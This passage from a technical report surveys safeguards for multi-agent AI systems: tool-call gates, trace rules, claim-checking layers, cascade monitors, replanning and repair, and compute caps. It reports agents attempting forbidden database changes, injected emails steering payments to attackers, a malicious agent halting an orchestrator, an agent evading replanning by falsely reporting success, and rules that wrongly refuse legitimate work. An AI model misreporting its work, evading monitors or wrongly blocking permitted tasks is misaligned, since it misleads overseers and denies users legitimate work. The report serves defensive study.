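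The rules also flagged 333 of the 422 programs that a coding agent tried to run after receiving risky instructions. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the results are stronger evidence of how well rules can cover known risks than unfamiliar ones.

### From a legal duty to a rule

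A company's most important rules often come from laws and contracts, which don't mention tool calls. Besanson's SARC design turns them into rules in stages. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system and override its output. The company first decides what this means for its purchasing agents, then writes a test that a program can evaluate, and finally attaches a response. For the €50,000 purchase rule mentioned earlier, the result has five parts:

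| Part | Purchase-order rule |
|---|---|
| Source | Article 14 |
| Class | Needs a human decision |
| Test | The tool creates a purchase order, and the amount is at least €50,000 |
| Where it runs | Before the action |
| Response | Hold for up to 600 seconds, then deny |

A rule's class determines when it should run. A rule that forbids something outright has to run before or during the action. A rule that only discourages something, such as spending too quickly, can run afterwards and slow down the next purchase. Besanson also requires a stated trade-off between false alarms and missed violations for each rule.

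The company chose the figures of €50,000 and 600 seconds, which do not appear in Article 14, and a court might disagree with the choice. Even with a perfect log, the company could then prove only that the gateway had enforced the wrong rule. Besanson accepts this and recommends that every rule have an owner, an approval record and a history of changes, so that people revise it when the legal interpretation changes.

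He tested the design in a simulation with 1,000 purchase orders per run and an agent rewarded for spending. When checks ran only after the purchases, an average of 26.8 large orders per run went through without approval. With a gate before the purchase, none did, and ordinary if-then rules in the dispatching program also stopped them all. He then made the gate's check miss 10 percent of violations and its enforcement fail 5 percent of the time, and an average of 3.66 got through per run. That is close to the 3.9 predicted by multiplying the rates, 26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95). The simulation contains no language model, so it can't show how an agent responds to a refusal.

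### When a refusal helps to finish the task

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied that response with real models on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and a scorer checks the final state of the booking database. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids. If an agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, the tool returns a success message and the agent tells the customer that the cancellation succeeded. Of the failures observed, 78 percent were silent, meaning that the database was wrong but no error message appeared.

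The researchers added four gates, each a short program that reads the database before a change and either allows or blocks it. The gates check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before editing it. The researchers ran GPT-4o mini on 50 tasks, five times each, with and without the gates.

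The success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts, which matters more to a company that gets only one attempt per customer, rose from 8 to 26 percent.

A gate can help only if it refuses a tool call, and at least one gate did in 83 of the 250 runs. On the 26 tasks where this happened, the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be chance. Blocking a bad change leaves the database intact, so the agent can still make the right one. The refusal message may also help by explaining the rule, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

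In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents without gates handled this correctly at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with gates did so every time, because the gate took its facts from the database instead of from the customer. A gate can guarantee that a particular change won't happen, but it can't give the agent a better plan. In another task, the gate refused the forbidden change each time, but the agent kept trying to make it and failed all five attempts.

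The gates also varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's correct solution, and included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that they had left out of the main experiment:

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Change in success if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Read before editing | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 |
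| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, although it was deterministic and read the true state of the database. The researchers credit nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. It is the only gate whose removal lowered success, but the drop was only two points, compared with an overall gain of twelve. The gates evidently interact, so the table shows which gates make mistakes more reliably than it shows how much each contributes.

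A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also attempted forbidden changes, and the same gates raised its success rate from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. That result has not been replicated, and both models are well behind those of late 2026. Newer models may break such rules less often, which would leave less for the gates to correct. The gates did not improve success on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the rate went from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, a difference within the range of chance. Reddy and colleagues explain that the retail tools already reject many invalid requests, and that one of the gates had a bug that blocked corrected retries.

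Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found more violations for gates to block in retail. Their system uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, then enforces those rules without using a language model. They measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules so that the system wasn't judged by its own. The share of calls changing the retail database that broke these rules fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent, and the agent made nearly as many changes as before. Most of the refused calls were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. A retail tool can easily check whether an order is still open, but it has no record of whether the customer confirmed a change.

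On the airline tasks, violations fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent, but the number of changes also fell, from 353 to 116. An agent that does less will break fewer rules, so the share of conversations that succeeded without any violation is more informative. That share rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent.

### Permitted steps that do harm together

Suppose a supplier ships the company's €6,000 order in two batches, and the buyer makes two payments of €3,000. Each payment is below the €5,000 limit, so neither needs a manager's approval, even though the full order does. This can happen without the buyer trying to evade the rule. The gateway can't catch it by checking each call separately, but it can with a rule that covers the whole trace, the record of everything done so far. For example, it could add up all payments for the same order and compare the total with €5,000.

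*PolicyGuide* (2026), *AgentLTL* (2026) and other recent systems check the steps an agent takes in this way. In an example from *AgentLTL*, one run of a coding agent follows all three procedural rules and another breaks all three, but both end with the same answer, so a check on the answer alone would not distinguish them.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured what the history adds. They describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier that the account has paid before. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email from an attacker. A rule that flags every unapproved transfer treats the runs alike. A rule over the trace can flag a transfer to payee *p* only when

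transfer(*p*) ∧ ¬◆known(*p*),

where ◆ means "at some earlier point in the run". In words, the agent is about to pay somebody who has never appeared in the account's records.

In recorded runs, the simple rule flagged 11 of 25 harmless banking runs (44 percent), while the history rule flagged 6 (24 percent). The history rule also caught fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0 percent compared with 79.2 percent for the simple rule. The reduction in false alarms was only five runs, but a larger comparison across many models supports it. Among 700 harmless banking runs, the history rule removed 75 false alarms. It added none because it flags only a subset of what the simple rule flags.

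The rule depends on a trustworthy record of known payees. When outside text could enter that record, the rule missed 94 percent of the bad transfers it had previously caught. Kekatos and colleagues then counted a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. In their tests, this restored the lost detections without causing more false alarms.

The gateway also needs a complete history, which is harder to get in a team of agents. The price researcher's search, the contract checker's approval and the buyer's payment must all reach the same log in the right order. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system that tracks information from one agent to another, so that a rule about a payment can depend on where the price came from. A rule may also need facts that don't exist. Kekatos and colleagues could not test a rule such as "the customer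 must have agreed within the last 24 hours" on the recorded attack runs they examined, because the runs had no real timestamps and hardly any approvals.

Some designers give the history to a language model instead of writing rules over it. In *PolicyGuide*, a second model reads the policy and the conversation before each reply to the user, and again after the system intercepts an unauthorised change. This approach can handle policies that are hard to state exactly, but every check requires a model call. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt another group's similar checker, the simulated conversations took 74 percent longer on average, while their own rules took microseconds. Besanson also objects that a second model can be as unpredictable as the agent it supervises.

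### A valid payment at the wrong price

The payment for the overpriced chairs passes every rule discussed so far, including the history rule if the company has paid the supplier before. Only the price in the database, €100 per chair, is wrong.

The gateway could check the request against facts that the agents can't get wrong. The NOMOS gate takes facts only from tool results and what the user says, never from the agent's own statements. If the buyer writes that a manager has approved a payment, the gate ignores it. But this doesn't catch the wrong chair price, because the buyer gets the price by querying the supplier database, so it counts as a tool result. To catch it, the gateway needs a source that the agents don't write to, such as the accounting ledger.

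With the ledger, a rule could refuse any unit price more than 25 percent above the median of the past year's purchases. If chairs have cost €50, the limit is €62.50 and the €100 payment fails. As with the baggage gate, the rule can be wrong even when the data is correct. It would refuse a justified purchase after a sharp price rise, and it doesn't cover goods the company has never bought. Somebody also has to maintain the ledger, choose the margin and handle exceptions.

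Some errors give a rule no suitable number to compare. If the contract checker misreads a clause and tells the buyer that the chairs are returnable, the mistake lies in the meaning of a sentence. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules about risky actions against 571 agent records, many of them harmful only because of what the agent wrote. The rules flagged 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Errors like this need checks on the messages between agents.

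### Harms that nobody wrote a rule for

A gate built from a list of prohibitions allows anything the list omits. In the retail test of NOMOS, 40 violations got past the gate, and 21 of them broke two clauses of the written policy for which the system had produced no rule. One clause concerned refunds to the wrong card, and the other concerned exchanging an item for itself. The researchers' hand-written checklist had missed the same violations. The researchers found them only after asking another model to review a sample and investigating the disagreements.

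If people have trouble writing rules that cover a written policy, they will do worse with dangers that nobody has written down. Language models can help draft rules, but they also leave gaps. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the household robot, including one against heating unsuitable objects on the stove. The resulting check didn't flag a kettle full of wine as dangerous.

A safer approach is to refuse every action that no rule permits, as with a list of approved suppliers, so that unforeseen actions are refused by default. Individual rules can also be written to refuse by default. Yu and colleagues distinguish "refuse if the ticket is basic economy" from "refuse unless the customer has confirmed". If the relevant fact is missing, a call passes the first rule but fails the second, so they prefer the second form for confirmations and authorisations.

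Refusing tool calls by default still requires foresight. A permitted tool can have effects that its users didn't expect, and the rules will block any legitimate call that nobody thought to permit.

### Rules that refuse legitimate work

Some bad rules are easy to recognise once they run. The language model in NOMOS turned the instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. Simple checks on the rules and the list of tools found structural defects in 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13 percent of those for retail.

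Other rules work as written but misstate the policy. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule prohibited requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations through the gate. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A company can run the same test on its own records before enabling a new rule, though old records won't show how an agent would respond to the refusals.

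The hardest cases arise when a generally sound rule gives the wrong result. One NOMOS rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. In the banking tests, it stopped every attempt to pay an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. The purchasing team would have the same problem with the first invoice from any new supplier. In a simulated workplace chat, a correction that broadened one rule stopped all the attacks that had been getting through (15 in 105 tests), but success on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

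A company can send doubtful cases to a person instead of refusing them, but people have limited time. Besanson treats the approvals as a queue. Suppose two managers each need six minutes per decision on average, and requests arrive at random. If *ρ* is the share of the managers' time that the requests take up, his formula for the average wait simplifies to

6*ρ*² / (1 − *ρ*²) minutes.

Together, the two managers can decide 20 requests an hour. With eight requests an hour, *ρ* is 0.4 and the average wait is just over one minute. With 16, *ρ* is 0.8 and the average wait is almost eleven minutes, so the gateway's 600-second limit would make it refuse many legitimate orders before a manager had reviewed them. The managers could go faster by reading less carefully, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did when permission requests piled up, but their approvals would be less reliable.

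Stating the rules in the agents' prompts can also shorten the queue. If this cut the load from 16 requests an hour to eight, it would reduce the wait about as much as hiring a third manager.

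## Checking messages, stopping a cascade and recovering

Rules at the payment tool can't catch the contract checker's mistaken message that the chairs are returnable, so software has to check the message before the buyer acts on it. If the check comes too late, somebody has to decide what to halt, what to reverse and how to finish the job.

### From a message to a list of claims

Xie and colleagues, whose equation describes how a false claim spreads, also built software to slow the spread. Their "governance layer" intercepts every message between agents without changing which agents read which others.

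The layer first has a language model split each message into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check one at a time. A report from the price researcher might contain the claims that the company wants forty chairs, that a supplier charges €100 per chair, and that the supplier can deliver by Friday.

Next, the layer compares each claim with a lineage graph, a running record of who claimed what, when, and which claims support or contradict each other. The graph separates confirmed claims from unverified ones. A small model trained to compare statements checks each new claim against the confirmed ones, and the layer gives it a label:

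- **Green:** the confirmed claims imply it. The layer passes it on and records it as confirmed.
- **Red:** it contradicts a confirmed claim. The layer blocks it.
- **Yellow:** the confirmed claims don't settle it either way.

If the graph already contains the employee's order for forty chairs, "the company wants forty chairs" is green and "the company wants fourteen chairs" is red. The claim about the delivery date is yellow because nothing in the graph supports or contradicts it.

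Most claims in real runs are undecided, so the layer's overhead depends largely on how it handles them. In Speed mode, it passes these yellow claims on with a tag marking them as uncertain. In Balanced mode, it verifies them only if they come from influential agents, such as one that summarises the others' work. In Strict mode, it verifies them all. To verify a claim, the layer retrieves outside evidence and has a language model judge the claim against it. The claim then turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence is inconclusive.

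If even one claim in a message is red, the layer returns the whole message to its sender with the rejected claim, the evidence against it and an instruction to rewrite. An agent could repeat the same mistake forever, so the layer caps the number of retries. After the last retry, it removes any claim that is still red, attaches a warning to any unresolved yellow claim, and sends the rest of the message.

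The method depends on the confirmed claims being true. If the layer looks up the chair price in the supplier database and confirms a wrong figure, it will later label the correct price red and tell the agent that found it to rewrite its message.

### What lies behind "at least 89 percent"

To test the layer, Xie and colleagues planted one false claim per run in three frameworks. They stated the claim bluntly in a third of the runs and made it look legitimate in the rest. The tasks covered data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge.

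The layer was compared with three other defences. In self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail judges each message as a whole, and a placeholder replaces any message it finds unsafe. A control-flow guard checks whether one agent may hand over to another, but doesn't check the message's content.

| Defence | Result free of the false claim | Result free of it and usable | Tokens per good run | Seconds per good run |
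|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Governance layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Governance layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Governance layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail and the control-flow guard have respectable results in the first column because a run that produces nothing usable can't produce an infected result. Once a placeholder had replaced a message, later agents could rarely finish. The governance layer removes only the false claim from a message, which is probably why many more of its runs produced usable work.

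The paper's headline result is that the layer prevents infection in at least 89 percent of runs across its modes. This figure is the Speed-mode average over nine combinations of framework and attack, with individual results ranging from 58.3 to 100 percent. The blunt claims raise the average because they seldom succeed even against undefended teams. Without them, the averages are about 86 percent for Speed, 90 percent for Balanced and 93 percent for Strict. For one kind of disguised claim in LangGraph, all three modes protected 76.7 percent of runs, so the extra verification did not improve protection there.

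Strict mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed mode and protects five more runs per hundred. That might be worthwhile for a large payment, but probably not for a routine search.

The researchers also removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. When it found false claims but didn't block them, only 3.1 percent of runs ended clean, compared with 2.2 percent with no defence at all, and the runs used 34,991 tokens instead of 7,365. When it checked whole messages instead of separate claims, 40 percent of runs ended clean. All the runs in the main comparison contained a planted falsehood, so they provide little evidence of how often the layer would block a true claim in ordinary work.

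### Two ways to raise an alarm

Checking every claim is slow, so software can instead monitor the whole run and raise an alarm if it seems to be going wrong. Two systems from May 2026 do this in different ways.

In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) look for changes in how strongly agents influence one another, without judging whether any message is true. For each pair of agents, they estimate how much one agent's activity helps predict what the other does next, beyond what the other's own history predicts. They make separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tool results and execution behaviour, then combine them into a table.

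The table can be broken down into patterns of influence, much as a sound can be broken down into tones. Let *λ*<sub>1</sub> be the strength of the strongest pattern and *λ*<sub>2</sub> that of the next strongest. CASPIAN tracks the gap between them,

*g* = 1 − *λ*<sub>2</sub>/*λ*<sub>1</sub>.

Venkatesh and colleagues argue that influence in a healthy team can be strong without closing this gap, whereas in a cascade it grows while the gap shrinks. If both changes are abrupt, CASPIAN can raise the alarm in the same turn. Otherwise it watches for 1/*g* turns, rounded up (four turns for a gap of 0.25). It raises the alarm if the warning signs are present for at least half of those turns and the pattern has shifted or spread across channels.

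The tests used 727 scenarios, 558 with an attack and 169 without, in each of four frameworks. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, Venkatesh and colleagues detected 79.0 percent of the attacks with CASPIAN, and scored 74.3 percent for detection within five turns of the attack. In the AutoGen framework, CASPIAN detected 86.8 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for a language model that read the full record after the run. The paper reports a similar lead in the LLM Debate framework. That lead is less well supported, because the paper gives CASPIAN's detection rate there as 84.2 percent in one place, but none of its detailed results for that framework exceeds 76.1 percent.

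An alarm five turns after an attack may come too late to prevent damage. In the mesh frameworks that Xie and colleagues studied, contamination spread within three steps, so every agent could easily have adopted the error by then. Accidental errors may be even harder for CASPIAN to detect. The buyer looks up a chair price in the same way whether the price is right or wrong, so a wrong entry needn't change the pattern of influence.

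*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model as an auditor that reads the content of the run's record after every step and outputs either "continue" or "alarm". With an alarm, it also identifies the step that went wrong and the agent responsible. The auditor is meant to find the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one.

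The data consist of 1,158 sound runs and 1,114 failed runs in coding, mathematics and research tasks. In about two thirds of the failed runs, the researchers inserted the error, so they knew where it was. For the rest, language models proposed where the error was and then checked each other's proposals.

On runs kept out of training, the auditor named the exact step in 59.5 percent of the failures and raised a false alarm in 2.4 percent of the sound runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, found the step almost as often (54.0 percent) but raised false alarms in 43.2 percent of sound runs. AgentForesight appears, from its scores, to have raised an alarm in a little over three quarters of the failures. When it did, it missed the right step by an average of 0.59 steps.

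That is close enough to be useful, because Wang and colleagues found that the visible failure typically comes two thirds of a run after the error, so an alarm near the error could save much of the later work. But the auditor checks a step only after an agent has taken it, so if the decisive error is a payment, the money has gone before the alarm is raised.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the auditor on failures from other multi-agent systems. It identified the right step 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 38.1 percent for GPT-4.1. The percentages don't correspond to the same total number of runs, which suggests that each model's score covers only the runs in which it raised an alarm. If so, a model could score well by raising few alarms. The collection also contains no successful runs, so it can't show whether the low false-alarm rate would carry over to a new system.

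### Why most alarms may be false

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent sounds low, but it matters what the rate counts. If a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of correct messages, and a run has 40 messages, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run is

1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup> = 0.87.

The checker would interrupt 87 percent of the runs in which nothing was wrong. To interrupt only 5 percent of them, it would have to flag no more than about one correct message in 780. These figures assume that false alarms are independent. If they cluster in a few unusual runs, fewer runs will be interrupted, but each of those will have several false alarms.

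Even a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per run can be too high when serious errors are rare. Suppose the purchasing team does 1,000 jobs and 20 of them contain a serious error. A detector that catches 79 percent of bad runs and flags 5 percent of clean ones will raise 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about one alarm in four is real. With AgentForesight's rates, about two in five alarms would be real.

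Test results can hide this problem because researchers usually include far more failures than a working system would have. More than three quarters of the CASPIAN scenarios contained an attack. At that proportion, a detector with the same 79 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate would be right in 98 percent of its alarms. A company that expected this accuracy in everyday use would get more false alarms than it had planned for, and its managers might start dismissing alarms without reading them.

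The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much disruption it would cause if the alarm were false. A weak alarm about the chair price could trigger a check against the accounting ledger, which takes a moment and does no harm if the price is right, but stopping all four agents needs stronger evidence.

### Circuit breakers, quarantine and compensation

A software circuit breaker, named after the electrical device, stops sending work to a component that keeps failing, so that other components don't waste effort on retries or build on bad results. After a pause, it may let one request through as a test. In Xie and colleagues' governance layer, the breaker trips when a sender runs out of retries, and it cuts off only the disputed claim. A designer could also have it cut off an agent or the whole run.

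Quarantine stops one branch of the work and lets the others continue. If the alarm concerns the chair price, the gateway can hold the payment and anything else that relies on the price, while the contract checker keeps reading the supplier's terms. To do this, the software needs a record of which work depends on which claim. The lineage graph provides part of that record, but a wrong price may also remain in the supplier database, where an agent on another job could find it, so the quarantine has to cover the database entry as well as the messages.

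Neither measure recovers money that the buyer has already paid. To recover it, the system needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets an earlier one, such as cancelling an order or asking for a refund. Compensation seldom restores the original state exactly. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee or may already have shipped the chairs, and nobody can take back the information in a sent email.

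Compensation works best if engineers plan it before the run. For each tool that changes something, they can specify the step that offsets it, and they can schedule irreversible steps as late as possible. When several steps need reversing, the usual order is last to first, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Every compensating action should carry an identifier, so that a retry after a lost reply doesn't claim the same refund twice. It should also go through the gateway like any other tool call, since an agent that has misunderstood the situation can cancel a good order by mistake.

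### How stopping halfway does harm

Suppose the company is changing suppliers. The buyer cancels the existing order for forty chairs, but an alarm stops the run before the buyer places the new one. The company now has no chairs on order, though it would have had forty if the agents had either finished or never started. Similarly, if an agent locks a database for maintenance, a halt can leave the database locked.

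A halt should therefore leave the outside world in an acceptable state, which sometimes means letting the agents take one more step. Engineers can mark the points where a job may safely stop and treat the steps between two of these points as a unit that the system either completes or reverses. In the example, the cancellation and the new order would form one unit. Placing the new order first would be simpler, but the company would risk paying for eighty chairs.

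The scores for usable results in the governance-layer tests don't measure this kind of harm. An abandoned run is scored as producing nothing, but an abandoned purchase can leave a company worse off than before.

Anyone who can trigger a halt can also misuse it. In tests of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system without special defences, a malicious agent got the orchestrator to end the task early in 70 percent of trials. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) ran these tests in *Kaer*, a November study of how a team of agents can change its plan without letting an untrustworthy agent take control of it.

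### Replanning from a fixed list of failures

When a step fails, the orchestrator usually revises the plan based on a report from the agent that failed. A malicious agent can use this report to steer the revision, and a confused agent could do the same by accident. Kaer removes the free text from the report. The agent must instead choose from a fixed list of conditions, such as "endpoint access denied" or "input artifact absent", and the planner receives only that choice from the agent. Everything else the planner reads comes from trusted records or its own earlier work.

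The planner can then rerun a step, reword its instructions, change its permissions or give it to another agent. It can also add a step, remove one, or change which earlier results a step receives. Finished steps stay as they are. Before the new plan takes effect, ordinary software checks that each agent will use only tools that it has and that the user permitted for the task. The software also checks that each agent's results will go only to agents allowed to receive them. The user must approve any step that needs permissions beyond these. A cap on the number of repairs prevents an endless loop.

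For example, if a supplier's website blocks the price researcher, that agent can report that it was denied access. The planner might then choose another source or another agent. The price researcher cannot add that the buyer should pay a particular supplier at once.

Mallick and colleagues built 14 tasks that require a change of plan, such as extracting data from invoices when the usual document reader is broken. They also devised 14 goals for a malicious agent, which gave 820 attack trials per system, and ran 70 ordinary trials per system to measure how much work it got done. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol:

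| System | Attacks blocked | Ordinary trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 91.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 64.3% |

ControlValve, on which Xie and colleagues modelled their control-flow guard, decides before the run which agents may follow which, so it rejects some steps that only turn out to be necessary during the run. Kaer can add such steps, but its agents can only send the planner reports from a fixed list. An agent that discovers that a missing figure is on a certain web page therefore can't tell the planner. Allowing free-text reports raised the success rate in ordinary trials by ten percentage points, but it also let through 199 attacks instead of 63.

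Kaer's advantage over ControlValve in blocking attacks almost disappeared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kaer blocked 79.9 percent of attacks and ControlValve blocked 78.7 percent. Kaer also completed fewer ordinary trials, 41.4 percent compared with 54.3 percent.

Kaer changes the plan only when something reports a failure, so an agent can evade it by skipping its work and reporting success. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this was the most effective attack, succeeding in 34 percent of trials. Honest agents cause the same problem when they don't detect their own errors. The contract checker misread the clause but would still report success.

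Mallick and colleagues therefore added a language model that compares each reported success with the instructions for that step. If the result falls short, the model can return only a failure from the same fixed list. Against a malicious agent that always reported success, this raised the share of blocked attacks from 86.6 to 96.8 percent.

### Repairing the affected branch

Restarting the whole job after finding an error throws away correct work and may reproduce the error. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) instead tries to redo only the work that the error affected.

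Before the run, Dittany turns the user's request into a graph of the results the job needs. The graph specifies the conditions each result must meet and which later steps will use it. As results arrive, programs check formats, references and sums, while a language model checks conditions that depend on meaning.

When a result fails, Dittany checks whether the step already had the inputs it needed. If so, it corrects or reruns that step. If not, it adds new steps or changes unfinished ones, and keeps every earlier result that still meets its conditions.

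The paper's example is a family trip with a budget of $3,000. One agent finds lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Both prices are correct, but together they exceed the budget by $600. None of the other lodging found so far both suits the family and costs less than the remaining $2,280, so choosing again from the same list would fail. Dittany keeps the route and transport, adds a new lodging search, and finds lodging for $1,980, which brings the trip to $2,700.

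In tests by Sun and colleagues with 9,000 tasks across 30 applications, Dittany raised the success rate from 58.0 to 84.8 percent with 17.9 percent more tokens. Reflexion, which tries again after writing a critique of the failed attempt, reached 63.5 percent with 56 percent more tokens. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and redoing everything after it reached only 58.2 percent, with 36 percent more tokens. But while Dittany improved 24 applications, it made no difference to two and did worse than no repair on four.

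Repair can also cause tasks to fail. With Dittany, 2,838 tasks that had failed without it succeeded, but 431 that had succeeded without it failed. Some of those 431 failures may reflect ordinary variation, since a model can answer differently each time it runs. Mistaken repairs are another likely cause, because Dittany reported a failure in 499 of 4,012 clean runs, or about one in eight. When Dittany could correct individual steps but not change the plan, the success rate fell to 52.5 percent, lower than when the errors were left uncorrected.

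For the overpriced chairs, a repair of this kind could keep the contract review and redo the price search and the choice of supplier, but it would not reverse a completed payment. Sun and colleagues also warn that Dittany may be unable to check whether an earlier result is still valid if there are effects outside the system that it can't observe. A repair based on the mistaken assumption that the first payment failed could pay twice.

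### When the checker is the same model

The agents and the checks in Dittany both ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Kaer, the check on reported successes used the same model as the planner. Using one model for both jobs is convenient and often cheap, but if the model tends to misread a certain kind of clause, the copy doing the checking may misread it too.

The most discouraging evidence comes from tests of self-reflection by Xie and colleagues, in which agents that reviewed their own messages kept the disguised claims out of the final result in only about 6 percent of runs. But besides using the same model as the message's author, a self-reviewing agent has read the same conversation, including the false claim, and has just written a reply that relies on it.

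The added check in Kaer suggests that this shared context may be much of the problem. The check used the planner's own model but received only the task, the instructions, the inputs and the result. Mallick and colleagues found that it cut successful attacks to about a quarter with two models and to about a sixth with another. However, these failures were fairly visible, such as a step for which no work had been done. A plausible misreading of a contract would be a harder test of whether two copies of a model share a blind spot.

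Dittany missed 988 of 4,746 failed runs, about one in five. Sun and colleagues don't separate the failures the model couldn't recognise from those the checks never covered. They also used DeepSeek V4 Flash to grade the final answers when a program couldn't. An error this model can't detect could therefore get past the agent, the checker and the grader, and the task would be counted as a success. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements may have correlated errors.

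Two other results offer only inconclusive support for using a different model. Xie and colleagues compared models at matching new claims with confirmed ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted 20.5 percent of unsupported claims, while a much smaller model trained for this job accepted 2.3 percent. Those percentages fit 9 and 1 out of 44 claims, a small sample, and the test compared a general model with a specialist. The AgentForesight auditor, built on a Qwen model, successfully monitored agents that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. But its training evidently mattered more than the change of model, since the same Qwen model scored 21 out of 100 for locating errors before Zhang and colleagues trained it and 66 afterwards.

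A proper test would give the same record of agents' mistakes to two checkers of equal general ability, one built on the agents' model and one on another, and compare which mistakes each missed. None of these five studies did that. In the meantime, a company can have the second checker read the contract directly, without first seeing the contract checker's answer.

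## Caps on tokens, calls, time and money

A second checker that reads the contract independently uses tokens, as does every retry, rewritten message and repaired branch. Without a limit on the total, agents can spend more on checking and repairing a job than the job is worth.

### What a compute envelope limits

A compute envelope can cap several things at once. One Amazon Web Services product for running agents stops an invocation by default after 75 rounds of reasoning and action, or after an hour. It also closes the session after eight hours. Developers can cap tokens too, but the product has no default token limit.

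Those limits catch different kinds of overrun. Seventy-five rounds can use few tokens or many, depending on how much text the model reads in each. *Token Budgets* includes a report of a single model call that used up to 2 million tokens, made by a component that was supposed to observe the agents' work. A cap on rounds would count that call as one round, while a token cap would catch it. Stopping a tool that hangs for an hour without calling the model requires a time limit.

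A cap on money differs from a cap on tokens because tokens vary in price. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a model that cost $0.27 per million tokens read and $1.10 per million written, so 100,000 tokens could cost from 2.7 to 11 cents.

Providers also limit the rate of use. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. These caps prevent sudden bursts, but not steady use that adds up to a large total. A team held to 10,000 tokens a minute can still use 14.4 million in a day.

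It is hard to know how high to set a cap. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, and their use varies widely between runs of the same problem, especially on expensive problems. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which identical runs differed by a factor of 30, but its own repeated runs differed by a factor of only 1.34, and predicting costs took little compute. A company with records of similar jobs can therefore use them as a guide, though it should expect an occasional job to cost far more than the records suggest.

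Another approach is to design the team to fit the budget. Yang and colleagues estimate what each available model will cost, choose the strongest set of models the budget allows, and then choose a topology. On mathematics and programming problems, this cut costs by up to 86 percent with similar accuracy. But the estimate assumes 500 input tokens per call, and an agent that resends its whole record every round soon exceeds that. Such a plan lowers the expected cost, but the system still needs a way to stop the run if the plan is wrong.

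### The public record of overruns

For *Token Budgets*, Sajjad Khan searched public GitHub bug reports for overruns in 21 popular projects for building or running agents. Each project either offered a budget setting or already had a report of runaway spending. Searches for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110: 63 confirmed overruns, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

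One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck repeatedly compressing its own record. Maintainers often fixed such bugs within a day or two. Khan found no case in which anyone had stopped an overrun before a user paid for it, but bug reports would seldom describe such a case.

Khan sorted all 110 reports by what drove up the cost:

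| Mechanism | Reports | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or wrong cost information | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context, so that each call reads more | 13 | 7 |
| Costs that grow through stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to many agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the framework silently ignored | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

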